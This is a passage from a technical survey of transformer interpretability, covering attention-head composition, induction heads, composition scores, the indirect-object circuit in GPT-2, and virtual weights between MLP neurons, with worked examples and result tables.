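Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived this expansion earlier the same year in *Attention is not all you need*, and Elhage and colleagues credited them with it. Dong and colleagues counted the paths by length. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ heads, because each path is determined by the $l$ layers it does not bypass and the head it uses in each. For 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives 144 paths through one head, 9,504 through two, about 8.9 trillion through eleven, and the same number through twelve. More than three-quarters of all paths go through at least eleven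 heads.

The number of connections between heads grows much more slowly. Choosing two layers and a head in each gives $\binom{L}{2}H^2$ pairs, which is quadratic in the number of layers. For 12 layers of 12 heads there are again 9,504, or 28,512 virtual weight matrices if one counts the connections to queries, keys and values separately. A long path contains no weights that are missing from the pairs. For a path through heads $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the matrix is

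$$W_U W^{h_3}_O \left(W^{h_3}_V W^{h_2}_O\right)\left(W^{h_2}_V W^{h_1}_O\right) W^{h_1}_V W_E,$$

and the two products in brackets are pairwise virtual weights. The trillions of paths are different routes through one network of a few thousand connections. Nor does anyone have to list them to get their sum, since an ordinary run of the model adds them all up layer by layer.

This makes pairs more practical to study, but a pair gives only the direct effect of one head on another. The total effect also includes every route through the layers in between. Between a head in the first layer and a head in the twelfth there are ten layers, each with 12 heads and a bypass, so what the first head writes can reach the last head's values by $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion. The virtual weight describes only the direct route, which bypasses all ten layers. If the attention patterns are held fixed,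 the total effect is the sum of the effects along all the routes. In a real run, the first head may also change where later heads attend, in which case the total is no longer a simple sum.

*An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a post from a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers, presents evidence that later heads in a trained four-layer transformer removed what an earlier head had written, through V-composition with that head. The earlier head's direct effect on the logits was misleading because paths through the later heads partly cancelled it.

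Dong and colleagues proved that, if the size of the weights is bounded, attention layers without residual connections or MLPs quickly make the vectors at all positions the same. This happens because each head averages over positions, so a long path averages many times. Residual connections prevent this by creating short paths.

Dong and colleagues then trained three small networks, with six layers and two or three heads each, to memorize random labels for sentences, sort letters, and find which points in a set lie on its convex hull. They randomly sampled paths of a given length through the trained networks and made predictions from the sum of those paths alone. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. The researchers concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

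That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment favors short paths. A network with six layers of two heads has 12 paths through one head and 240 through four, so a sample of the same size covers a much smaller share of the four-head paths. The experiment could easily miss work that the long paths do jointly. The paths are also not independent members of an ensemble, as Dong and colleagues acknowledged. In the two-layer language model, each first-layer head is in 13 of the 169 paths, so deleting it removes all 13.

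### Queries, keys and induction heads

The expansion of the logits treats the attention patterns as given, but the second layer's patterns depend on the first layer's output. If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$ after the first layer, a second-layer head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Each vector is a sum of 13 parts, the embedding and 12 head outputs, so the score expands into another 169 terms for each second-layer head.

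One of these terms has embeddings on both sides, as in the first layer. In 12 others, a first-layer head contributes to the query (Q-composition), and in another 12, one contributes to the key (K-composition). The remaining 144 have a first-layer head on each side. Q- and K-composition change where the second-layer head attends. Unlike V-composition, they don't make two heads act like one.

Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models used K-composition mostly for induction heads, their name for second-layer heads that continue repeated sequences. If the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. For example, in the text "the Potters and Pot", the model splits "Potters" into "Pot" and "ters". At the final "Pot", an induction head attends to "ters" and predicts it.

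A one-layer model cannot match the current "Pot" to the earlier "ters", because the key at "ters" contains only "ters". In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can attend to the previous token and copy it forward one position. A second-layer head can then build its key at "ters" from the copied "Pot".

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Matches the final "Pot" |
|---|---|---|---|
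| 1 | the | none | no |
| 2 | Pot | the | no |
| 3 | ters | Pot | yes |
| 4 | and | ters | no |
| 5 | Pot | and | no |

In the expansion of the score, this is the term

$$t_i^\top\; W_E^\top\, W^{h_2}_{QK}\, W^{h_1}_{OV}\, W_E\; t_{j-1},$$

with $h_1$ for the previous-token head and $h_2$ for the induction head. The token on the right is the one before position $j$, since that is what $h_1$ copied. The head needs the matrix in the middle to give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. Inside it is the virtual weight matrix $W^{h_2}_K W^{h_1}_O$. The previous-token head can write its copies in directions that differ from those of the ordinary embeddings, and if $W^{h_2}_K$ reads mainly those directions, the "Pot" at position 2 does not attract the head's attention.

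The other half of the mechanism is an OV matrix that copies. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test for both halves. A positive eigenvalue of an expanded OV matrix means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is roughly copying. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. For every induction head in the model, the eigenvalues of both the OV matrix and the K-composition term above were overwhelmingly positive.

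Choosing these heads for their strong K-composition does not make the argument circular. A strong connection can just as well have negative eigenvalues, and nothing in the selection favored positive ones in the OV matrices. Eigenvalues are an imperfect measure of copying, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

A behavioural test gave the same result. Elhage and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. When the current token hasn't appeared before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and do almost nothing.

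Attention patterns show an induction head attending to "ters" and a previous-token head attending one position back, but not that the second makes the first possible, because that link is in the weights. The mechanism in the table isn't the only possible one. In models that add position information to the stream itself, as GPT-2 does, heads can also find the next position by using the positions directly.

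### Measuring composition

The 144 pairs of heads in a two-layer model have three kinds of connection each. To find the strong ones, Elhage and colleagues reduced each connection to a single number, now usually called the composition score. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of $W^{h_2}_{QK}$, and the V-composition score uses $W^{h_2}_{OV}$ instead of $W^{h_2}_{QK}$. Dividing by the norms of the separate matrices keeps heads from getting high scores just because their weights are large.

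Two heads with no relation to each other still have a score above zero. To find this chance level, call the earlier matrix $A$ and the later one $B$. The singular value decomposition describes $A$ as writing along a set of perpendicular directions with strengths $a_j$, and $B$ as reading along another set with strengths $b_i$. *formalizing composition*, a post about this score, uses the decomposition to write the norm of the product in terms of the angles $\theta_{ij}$ between the two sets. Dividing by the norms of $A$ and $B$ gives

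$$\text{score}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} b_i^2 a_j^2 \cos^2\theta_{ij}}{\sum_i b_i^2\;\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between read and write directions. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with each axis. The chance level is therefore $1/d$ for the squared score, whatever the strengths, and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the score itself, which is 0.036 for a stream of 768 dimensions.

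The highest possible score is 1, but a pair of heads reaches it only if each uses a single direction and those directions coincide. If both heads use 64 directions with equal strength and span the same part of the stream, the average squared cosine is 1/64 and the score is 0.125. For such heads, even a score of 0.1 is close to the maximum. *formalizing composition* reports a fix by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, who changed the denominator so that two matrices with the same directions, ranked in the same order, get a score of 1.

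Scoring above chance is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives how much the overlap between random 64-dimensional subspaces varies. Its formula implies that in 768 dimensions, almost all scores would lie within about 3 percent of chance if all directions had equal strength. But trained weights are not random, and even the kind of weight pairing in GPT-2 that came closest to the random distribution had a noticeably different spread.

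Elhage and colleagues subtracted the chance level, which they measured on random matrices of the same shapes, and drew a diagram of what remained. The diagram showed only K-composition, between one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. They concluded that most heads took no part in any substantial composition.

The diagram was wrong. A head's QK and OV matrices have 768 × 768 entries but a rank of at most 64, and Elhage and colleagues had written a library to compute with them efficiently. One of its shortcuts moved a factor from one end of a product to the other. This is valid for eigenvalues, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero ones, but not for the Frobenius norm. With

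$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

both products have only zero eigenvalues, but $AB$ has a norm of 1 and $BA$ is zero. In place of the norm of $(W^{h_2}_Q)^\top W^{h_2}_K W^{h_1}_O W^{h_1}_V$, the library computed the norm of a product such as $W^{h_2}_K W^{h_1}_O W^{h_1}_V (W^{h_2}_Q)^\top$.

In that product, $W^{h_1}_V$ is next to the induction head's query weights. The product's norm is large if the later head builds its query from the same kind of information that the earlier head copies into the key. An induction head needs this because it compares the current token with a copied one. The faulty score therefore picked out induction heads very well and suppressed other kinds of composition.

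Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later published a corrected diagram alongside the original. It still showed K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads, but this was no longer the only important connection. The model had more composition overall than the original diagram showed, mainly because two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attended to the last several tokens, which could help them match more than one token of context. The bug in the original diagram affected no other figure, so the evidence from eigenvalues and random sequences still stands.

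Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the correct score for a different, publicly available two-layer attention-only model. Two of its first-layer heads attended to the previous token, but only one of them had a high K-composition score with the strongest induction head. Many unrelated pairs of heads also had fairly high scores.

They blame the weights $b_i^2 a_j^2$ in the average. If one of a head's 64 directions is ten times as strong as each of the others, it gets 61 percent of that head's weight, and the score mostly reflects where this one direction points. Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, ignores the strengths and measures only how much the two subspaces overlap. It was high for both previous-token heads and low for all other pairs. But without the strengths, a direction along which a head writes almost nothing counts as much as its main one.

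Neither measure shows what information passes between two heads. A high score means that much of what one head writes lies in the subspace the other reads from. Identifying the information requires examining the expanded matrices or running an experiment.

### Removing paths by length

The composition scores suggested that virtual attention heads were unimportant in the two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues wanted to check this because 144 weak terms could still add up to a strong effect. They could not delete the terms directly, because a two-head term exists only in the expanded equation, and setting a first-layer head's output to zero would also remove its single-head term.

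They solved this by running the model several times on the same text, each time putting the previous run's head outputs into the stream.

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern. All later runs use these frozen patterns.
2. Run it again, saving each head's output but adding zero to the stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone. Since every head read a stream with only embeddings in it, the saved outputs contain only single-head terms.
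3. Run it a third time and add the outputs saved in step 2, again saving what the heads compute. The logits now contain the direct path and all single-head terms. The second-layer heads have read a stream that includes first-layer outputs, so what they compute this time includes the two-head terms.
4. Run it once more with the outputs saved in step 3. In a two-layer model, this restores the full logits.

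The terms are easier to track when the stream is a single number. Suppose the embedding is 1 and each layer has one head. The first layer's head multiplies its input by 2, and the second layer's head multiplies its input by 3. The full model gives $(1+2)(1+3) = 12$.

| Step | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 | Final stream | Saved from layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
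| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | none needed |

The direct path contributes 1, the two single-head paths contribute 5, and the two-head path contributes the remaining 6.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much each step changed the loss. In their model, the step from single-head to two-head terms lowered the loss only slightly. They concluded that the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer, deserved more study than the virtual heads. The change measured at each step depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because the terms add up in the logits but not in the loss. Terms added last can only improve on the predictions that earlier terms have already made. Elhage and colleagues also warned that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

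The small effect applies only to V-composition. In step 2, the induction heads receive nothing from the first layer, but they still attend to the right tokens because their patterns come from the normal run in step 1. Step 3 adds their saved outputs to the stream. The experiment therefore counts what they copy from those tokens as single-head terms of the second layer, even though the heads could not have found the tokens without the previous-token head. Measuring K-composition in the same way would require letting the patterns change and removing the first layer's outputs only from the keys. Elhage and colleagues mentioned that such variants were possible, but reported results only for the version with frozen patterns.

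## Connections between attention heads in GPT-2 and other trained models

Composition scores helped Elhage and colleagues find induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. To check whether the scores also work in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, researchers need a circuit they already know from other evidence. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour.

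### Indirect objects as a test case

Given the text "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of about two dozen attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first and record that the name has occurred before. Inhibition heads move this information to the end of the text, where mover heads copy a name into the prediction. The information enters the mover heads' queries and lowers their attention to "John", so they copy "Mary".

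Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. The circuit has an example of each kind of composition. Duplicate-token head 3.0 writes to the values of inhibition head 7.9, which writes to the queries of mover head 9.9. Previous-token head 4.11 writes to the keys of induction head 5.5.

The task does not require such a long chain. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task with six names. One layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names, and the other wrote roughly the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name mostly cancelled out. The connections in GPT-2 therefore cannot be deduced from the task.

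Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed composition scores for connections in GPT-2's circuit and found that the scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues got similar results. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by score and measured how well the top-ranked pairs picked out the 36 of 144 heads they had labelled as part of the circuit. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking because a quarter of the heads are labelled.

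| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |

The composition score beat chance only for connections to keys, which had also worked in the two-layer model. The Projection Kernel, which ignores the strengths of a head's directions, did better for all three kinds of connection (to queries, keys and values). It also did better on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. But in this test, any pair of circuit heads counts in a measure's favour, even if nothing passes between them. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not intervene on the connections.

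Averaging explains much of the noise, because the squared composition score is an average over all the directions in which the earlier head writes. Suppose a head writes along 64 directions with equal strength, and a later head reads one of them with a squared score 20 times the chance level and the other 63 at chance. That direction alone has a score of 0.16, compared with 0.036 for chance. The squared score of the whole head is only $(63 + 20)/64$, or 1.3 times chance, which gives a score of 0.041. A difference that small is easy to miss among thousands of pairs of heads.

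### Splitting a head into 64 parts

Merullo and colleagues therefore scored the directions separately. The singular value decomposition writes a head's OV matrix as a sum,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which each term is a matrix of rank one. Term $i$ reads the stream along the single direction $v_i$ and writes along the single direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. The terms run from strongest to weakest, so part 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6.

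The decomposition starts from the product $W_O W_V$, so its parts do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the value vector. But it forces the directions to be perpendicular, and the model's own signals may not be.

For a single part, the composition score becomes simple. With the queries of a later head as the target, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^\top u_i\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F}.$$

The strength $s_i$ cancels, so a weak part can score as high as a strong one.

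Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 64 parts of inhibition head 8.6 connects to the queries of mover head 9.9. Part 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the head's average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest would typically be between two and two and a half standard deviations above average. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant part. In duplicate-token head 3.0, two parts had unusually strong connections to the values of the inhibition heads. Each comparison was with the rest of the same head, not with a random matrix.

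The method failed for keys. No part of previous-token head 4.11 stood out as a writer to the keys of induction head 5.5. A plausible reason is that a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which presumably takes many directions, while an inhibition head only has to pass on which of two names to avoid, which takes one number.

### Removing and steering the parts

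To see whether GPT-2 uses these parts, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and rebuilt the head's weights from the rest. They then measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the part with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent, but it had little effect for head 7.3.

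These drops are modest, but each involved only one part of one head, and several inhibition heads do the same job. In another test, Merullo and colleagues kept only one part of each inhibition head. Keeping the part with the highest composition score reduced the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping the strongest part instead reduced it to 0.04, so inhibition evidently depends on directions other than those in which these heads write most strongly.

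Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's output with a multiple of one part's write direction. For part 8.10.1, shifting the output one way along this direction made head 9.9 attend less to the first name in the text, and shifting it the other way made the head attend less to the second. This happened whichever name was the correct answer, so the part passes on a name's position, not the name itself. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect.

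Changing a direction can alter a model's output through a route the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues had pointed out in work on the same task. Merullo and colleagues therefore ran a standard test, in which they copied the activations along the inhibition directions from one prompt into a nearly identical one with a different answer. On average, this removed 97.5 percent of GPT-2's preference for the correct name, and GPT-2 switched to the other name on 35 percent of prompts. Makelov and colleagues had reported 111.5 and 45.1 percent for a direction they had optimized for this purpose, and −8 and 0 percent for a baseline. Merullo and colleagues got close to the optimized result with directions taken from the weights.

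The same parts also affect a different task. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a shopping list, then a second list with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing object. They varied together the outputs of the top parts of three inhibition heads. These outputs span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it made head 9.9 attend to different positions in the list, but with around ten objects the regions became small and fragmented. Choosing the region that matched the correct answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Choosing the region required knowing the answer, so this shows that the model's choice can be controlled, not that the model has a better way to solve the task.

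Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, has a comparable connection. Merullo and colleagues ran the model on prompts and found an inhibition head, 6.6, that affects mover head 9.5. A single part of the connection again dominated. Adding this part to checkpoints from earlier in training strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

### Searching without a known circuit

All of these tests started from pairs of heads that other researchers had already connected by running the model. As a first step towards finding circuits from weights alone, Merullo and colleagues scored every other head's connection to 7.9.6, one part of head 7.9, though they still relied on earlier experiments to choose that part. Many of the circuit's heads visibly stood out, but much less so when the researchers used the whole of head 7.9.

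Merullo and colleagues then looked for new inputs to the queries of mover head 9.9. Part 8.3.0, which nobody had linked to this head before, had the highest score. Head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am reading the", for example, it gives about 35 percent of its attention to an earlier "book", but only about 5 percent if the verb does not fit the noun. They guessed that head 8.3 directs head 9.9 to such words, but their experiments did not confirm any function for the connection. When they added the part's direction to the stream, head 9.9's attention to these words rose inconsistently, and only from 9 to 12 percent on average. Removing the part changed the inhibition score on the two-name task by less than 0.01.

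In models that use rotary position embeddings, including Llama 3 and many other newer models, Merullo and colleagues also could not compute their scores for queries and keys in the usual way. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so a head has a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens. The virtual weights $W_Q W_O$ and $W_K W_O$ are still fixed, and the researchers suggested scoring the query and key matrices separately but did not try it.

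Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used the decomposition to study single heads and did not model connections between them. They found that separate directions in one mover head, 9.6, serve separate functions, such as marking which entities are important.

### Scoring every pair of heads

Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible connection, including those to and from neurons, in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Wang used the ordinary composition score but compared each pair with its own baseline, the exact mean and variance the squared score would have if one of the two matrices were rotated at random. By this standard, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs were far from chance, some well above it and others well below. A score well below chance means that the later head mostly reads directions in which the earlier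 one does not write.

If most pairs differ clearly from random matrices, that difference is weak evidence that the model uses a given connection. Wang therefore also fitted baselines to the observed scores. This method comes from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once.

Wang then grouped GPT-2's heads into communities by the strength of their connections. One community contained all five heads that Wang counted as induction heads, along with two of the three main mover heads from the indirect-object circuit. Removing it reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7 percent. This confirms that the community matters, but removing every induction head should damage copying however the heads are connected, so the experiment provides little evidence about the connections themselves.

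A second intervention is more informative. Wang pooled the scores of all heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, using only the weights. Deleting this subspace destroyed 82 to 96 percent of induction in six models. Researchers would not have found it by looking for the directions with the most variance or the coordinates with unusually large values. However, the intervention tested a channel that many heads share, not a link between two particular heads.

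Head 4.7 is a similar puzzle in the map by Yamagiwa and colleagues. It overlaps strongly with many earlier and later heads, which makes it look like a hub. But it attends mostly to its own position, so it mostly writes information back to the token it came from. Later heads can read the original information from the stream anyway, and Yamagiwa and colleagues left open what the head contributes.

### Training a circuit finder

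Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict which connections in a transformer belong to a circuit. They represented the transformer as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and a virtual weight matrix $W_I W_O$ attached to each edge, and ran it on a prompt and on an altered version of that prompt. For each edge, they multiplied the source's activations by the virtual weights to get the source's contribution to the target's input. They also used the transposed matrix to carry the gradient of the task's loss back from the target to the source. The graph neural network took these vectors as input, along with the original activations and gradients. It could exchange information between edges that join end to end, which may help because the effect of one connection can depend on another.

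Tan and colleagues needed models whose circuits they knew for certain, which ruled out models trained on ordinary text. They compiled short programs into transformers, then trained new transformers to carry out the same computation with more natural-looking weights. These models have no normalization, so their virtual weights are exact. The network was trained on 25 combinations of model and task and tested on 16 others, the largest of which had a graph with 1,520 edges. The two available indirect-object models were not included.

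The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges. The network had a median of 0.946, or 0.926 when edges could not exchange information. Because the median circuit contained only 5.7 percent of the edges, a ranking can score high despite many errors near the top. When Tan and colleagues limited the predicted circuit to the size of the true one, a median of 53 percent of the predicted edges were correct, and the prediction recovered 46 percent of the true edges. For ACDC, an older method that removes edges one by one and checks the output, the corresponding figures were 71 and 56 percent.

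This network always received activations and gradients, so its results cannot show how well weights alone would do. Tan and colleagues came closer to testing this with a second method, in which they adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, to score each edge from features of its weights. Its median was 0.950, about the same as the main network's. On a finer-grained version of the measure, its median was 0.887, compared with 0.945 for the best version of the main network.

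PGExplainer's scores still depended on running the model. Tan and colleagues trained a new scorer for every model and task, adjusting it until the model gave the same output with only the selected edges intact. So the scorer could have used the weight features mainly to tell the edges apart and learned from the outputs which ones mattered. Testing the weights alone would require applying one trained scorer to new models without running them.

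## Connections between neurons in different MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called their limited progress on these layers a major weakness of their work. Neurons should be easier to study than heads in one respect, because each entry of $W_I W_O$ connects two specific neurons. But to interpret an entry, a researcher has to know what both neurons represent. Connections between neurons and tokens are the easiest to start with, because a token needs no interpretation.

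### Between tokens and neurons

The product $W_I W_E$ has a row for each neuron and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which a token's embedding raises a neuron's input. For a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, Elhage and colleagues wrote out the full input to the neurons at position $i$, leaving aside biases and normalization:

$$W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_I W^h_{OV} W_E\; t_j .$$

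This is the formula for the logits of a one-layer model, with $W_I$ in place of $W_U$. Each neuron has one list of weights for the current token and, for each head, another list for the tokens that the head attends to. In deeper layers, $W_I W_E$ gives only the direct part of a neuron's input, because earlier MLP layers also contribute. The product $W_U W_O$ gives each neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token.

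Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed translating all of a transformer's parameters into tokens in this way. They worked mostly with GPT-2 Medium, in which $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$. Researchers were already multiplying the residual stream by this matrix at intermediate layers to see which tokens it favored. To do the same for a neuron's read vector $k$, Dar and colleagues took a matrix $E'$ for which $W_E E'$ is the identity. The neuron's input from a stream vector $x$ is then

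$$k^\top x = (E'k)^\top (W_E^\top x),$$

the dot product of two lists of token scores, one for the neuron and one for the stream. With the standard choice of $E'$, however, the top tokens on a neuron's list represented its read vector poorly. They therefore used $W_E^\top$ instead of $E'$, which makes the list identical to the neuron's row of $W_I W_E$. In practice, then, they were reading virtual weights.

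In about 5 percent of neurons, the top 100 tokens for the read vector and the top 100 for the write vector had at least 15 in common. Two random lists of that length would share 0.2 tokens on average. The examples that Dar and colleagues printed often concern one topic, such as months or organs, but they all come from this 5 percent.

In a broader test on 60 movie reviews, the top tokens of a layer's most active parameter vectors overlapped more, on average, with the top tokens of the stream at that layer than with those of a randomly chosen stream vector. The lists of top tokens therefore reflect some of what the stream contains, but an average cannot show that any particular list describes its neuron.

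Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned the last three layers of GPT-2 Small to classify reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. The changes in read weights often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes in write weights did not. This is possibly because the fine-tuned model's output went to a classifier instead of predicting tokens, so training did little to encourage the last layers to write in the directions of particular words.

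Two experiments compared different models with the same vocabulary. The first used two copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, trained from different random seeds. After projection, their layers matched up in the right order, while without it the matching looked random. The second experiment, which transferred activations between models, was less successful. Dar and colleagues used the vocabulary to convert GPT-2 Medium's residual stream into that of GPT-2 Small, and fed the result to the three fine-tuned layers. Only 3 of 11 runs clearly beat the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing, reaching about 70 percent.

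Later studies found that vocabulary projections work best near the end of a model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studied copies of GPT-2 trained from five random seeds. Some neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and have little effect on most other tokens. Other neurons lower the logits of a set, such as tokens with an opening parenthesis. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise a set became common from about the middle of the model onwards, and neurons that lower one outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

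The projection shows a neuron's effect but not when the neuron is active. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that lower the logits of a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token is in that set, the opposite of what their effect might suggest. They suspect that the year neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and help to calibrate the prediction.

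Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, estimated how many neurons a vocabulary projection can describe. They trained three 24-layer models with 405 million parameters each and measured how far every neuron moves the next-token logits when it fires. Only about one neuron in twelve moved them by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits, and five-sixths of these neurons were in the last quarter of the model. Neurons below this threshold mainly affect later layers, so explaining them requires examining their connections to other neurons.

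### How many connections there are

GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons. Each of the 66 pairs of layers has a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of virtual weights. Every attention head between two MLP layers adds another matrix, $W_I W_{OV} W_O$, which connects neurons at different positions.

| Connection | Product | Matrices | Entries in total | Maximum rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token to neuron | $W_I W_E$ | 12 | 1.9 billion | 768 |
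| Neuron to token | $W_U W_O$ | 12 | 1.9 billion | 768 |
| Neuron to neuron, direct | $W_I W_O$ | 66 | 623 million | 768 |
| Neuron to neuron, through one head | $W_I W_{OV} W_O$ | 3,432 | 32 billion | 64 |

The 623 million direct virtual weights come from only about 57 million MLP parameters. The table leaves out routes through two or more heads.

### Why single entries are hard to interpret

With so many entries, some will be large by chance. A virtual weight is the length of the read vector times the length of the write vector times the cosine of the angle between them. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036, which is also the chance level for composition scores. Each pair of layers has 9.4 million pairs of neurons. If all their directions were random, about 50,000 pairs would have a cosine larger than 0.1 in magnitude, and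 the largest magnitude would be about 0.2.

The real threshold may be higher, because trained weights do not point in random directions. For example, if two layers mostly used the same 200 dimensions, the standard deviation would double to 0.07 even if the neurons were unrelated.

Small entries cannot simply be ignored either. Suppose 300 neurons in an earlier layer each have an activation of 1, all vectors have length 1, and the cosines with some later neuron are random. The contributions partly cancel, but their sum is typically about $\sqrt{300} \times 0.036 = 0.62$, three times the contribution of the strongest chance connection. If training gave all 300 weights the same sign, they would add up to about 8.6. A diagram that showed only the strongest connections could therefore omit most of a neuron's input.

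Polysemantic neurons also make these weights hard to interpret, because a single weight applies to every combination of things the two neurons respond to. Suppose a source neuron responds to dates and to French text, and a target neuron responds to names of months and to legal terms. The weight between them may be positive because dates often precede months, but it also makes French text push the target towards its response to legal terms. This resembles the "keep … in bay" errors of the one-layer attention model. Other neurons may correct the error, in which case the relation between dates and months is a sum over many weights. Some weights may also be interference weights that serve no purpose.

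Elhage and colleagues found it hard to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5 percent of the way through a model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Gurnee and colleagues looked for interpretable neurons by checking which ones fire on the same inputs in models trained from different seeds. On 100 million tokens, 4.2 percent of neurons in GPT-2 Small and 1.2 percent in GPT-2 Medium passed their threshold. These neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as a particular word, a letter of the alphabet, a comma in the previous position or a medical text.

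Other neurons may be interpretable too, but if only this 4.2 percent were, and they were spread evenly over the layers, about one connection in 580 would have an interpretable neuron at both ends. Problems like these led researchers to replace neurons with learned features.

### A connection that researchers tested

Gurnee and colleagues studied connections from neurons to attention heads, so they didn't have to interpret a second neuron. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token of a text when they have nothing useful to copy. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, attending fully to that token adds a vector 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A neuron that directs a head's attention there can therefore almost switch the head off.

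The first token is a special marker that is the same in every text, so its key $k_0$ is also always the same. The direct effect of a neuron with write vector $w$ on the head's score for this token is therefore proportional to

$$k_0^\top W_Q\, w,$$

up to the normalization divisor. The vector $W_Q w$ contains the virtual weights from the neuron to the head's query, and multiplying by $k_0$ combines them into one number with a known meaning.

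Neuron 3594 in layer 4 had the highest score in its layer for the first head of layer 5. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the neuron's contribution from the input of that head only. When they removed a positive activation, the head gave less attention to the first token and wrote a longer vector, as predicted. This is unusually direct evidence for a virtual weight, because the experiment removed only the term that the weight describes. They reported five more examples. The main example connects adjacent layers, so it provides little evidence about connections over longer distances.

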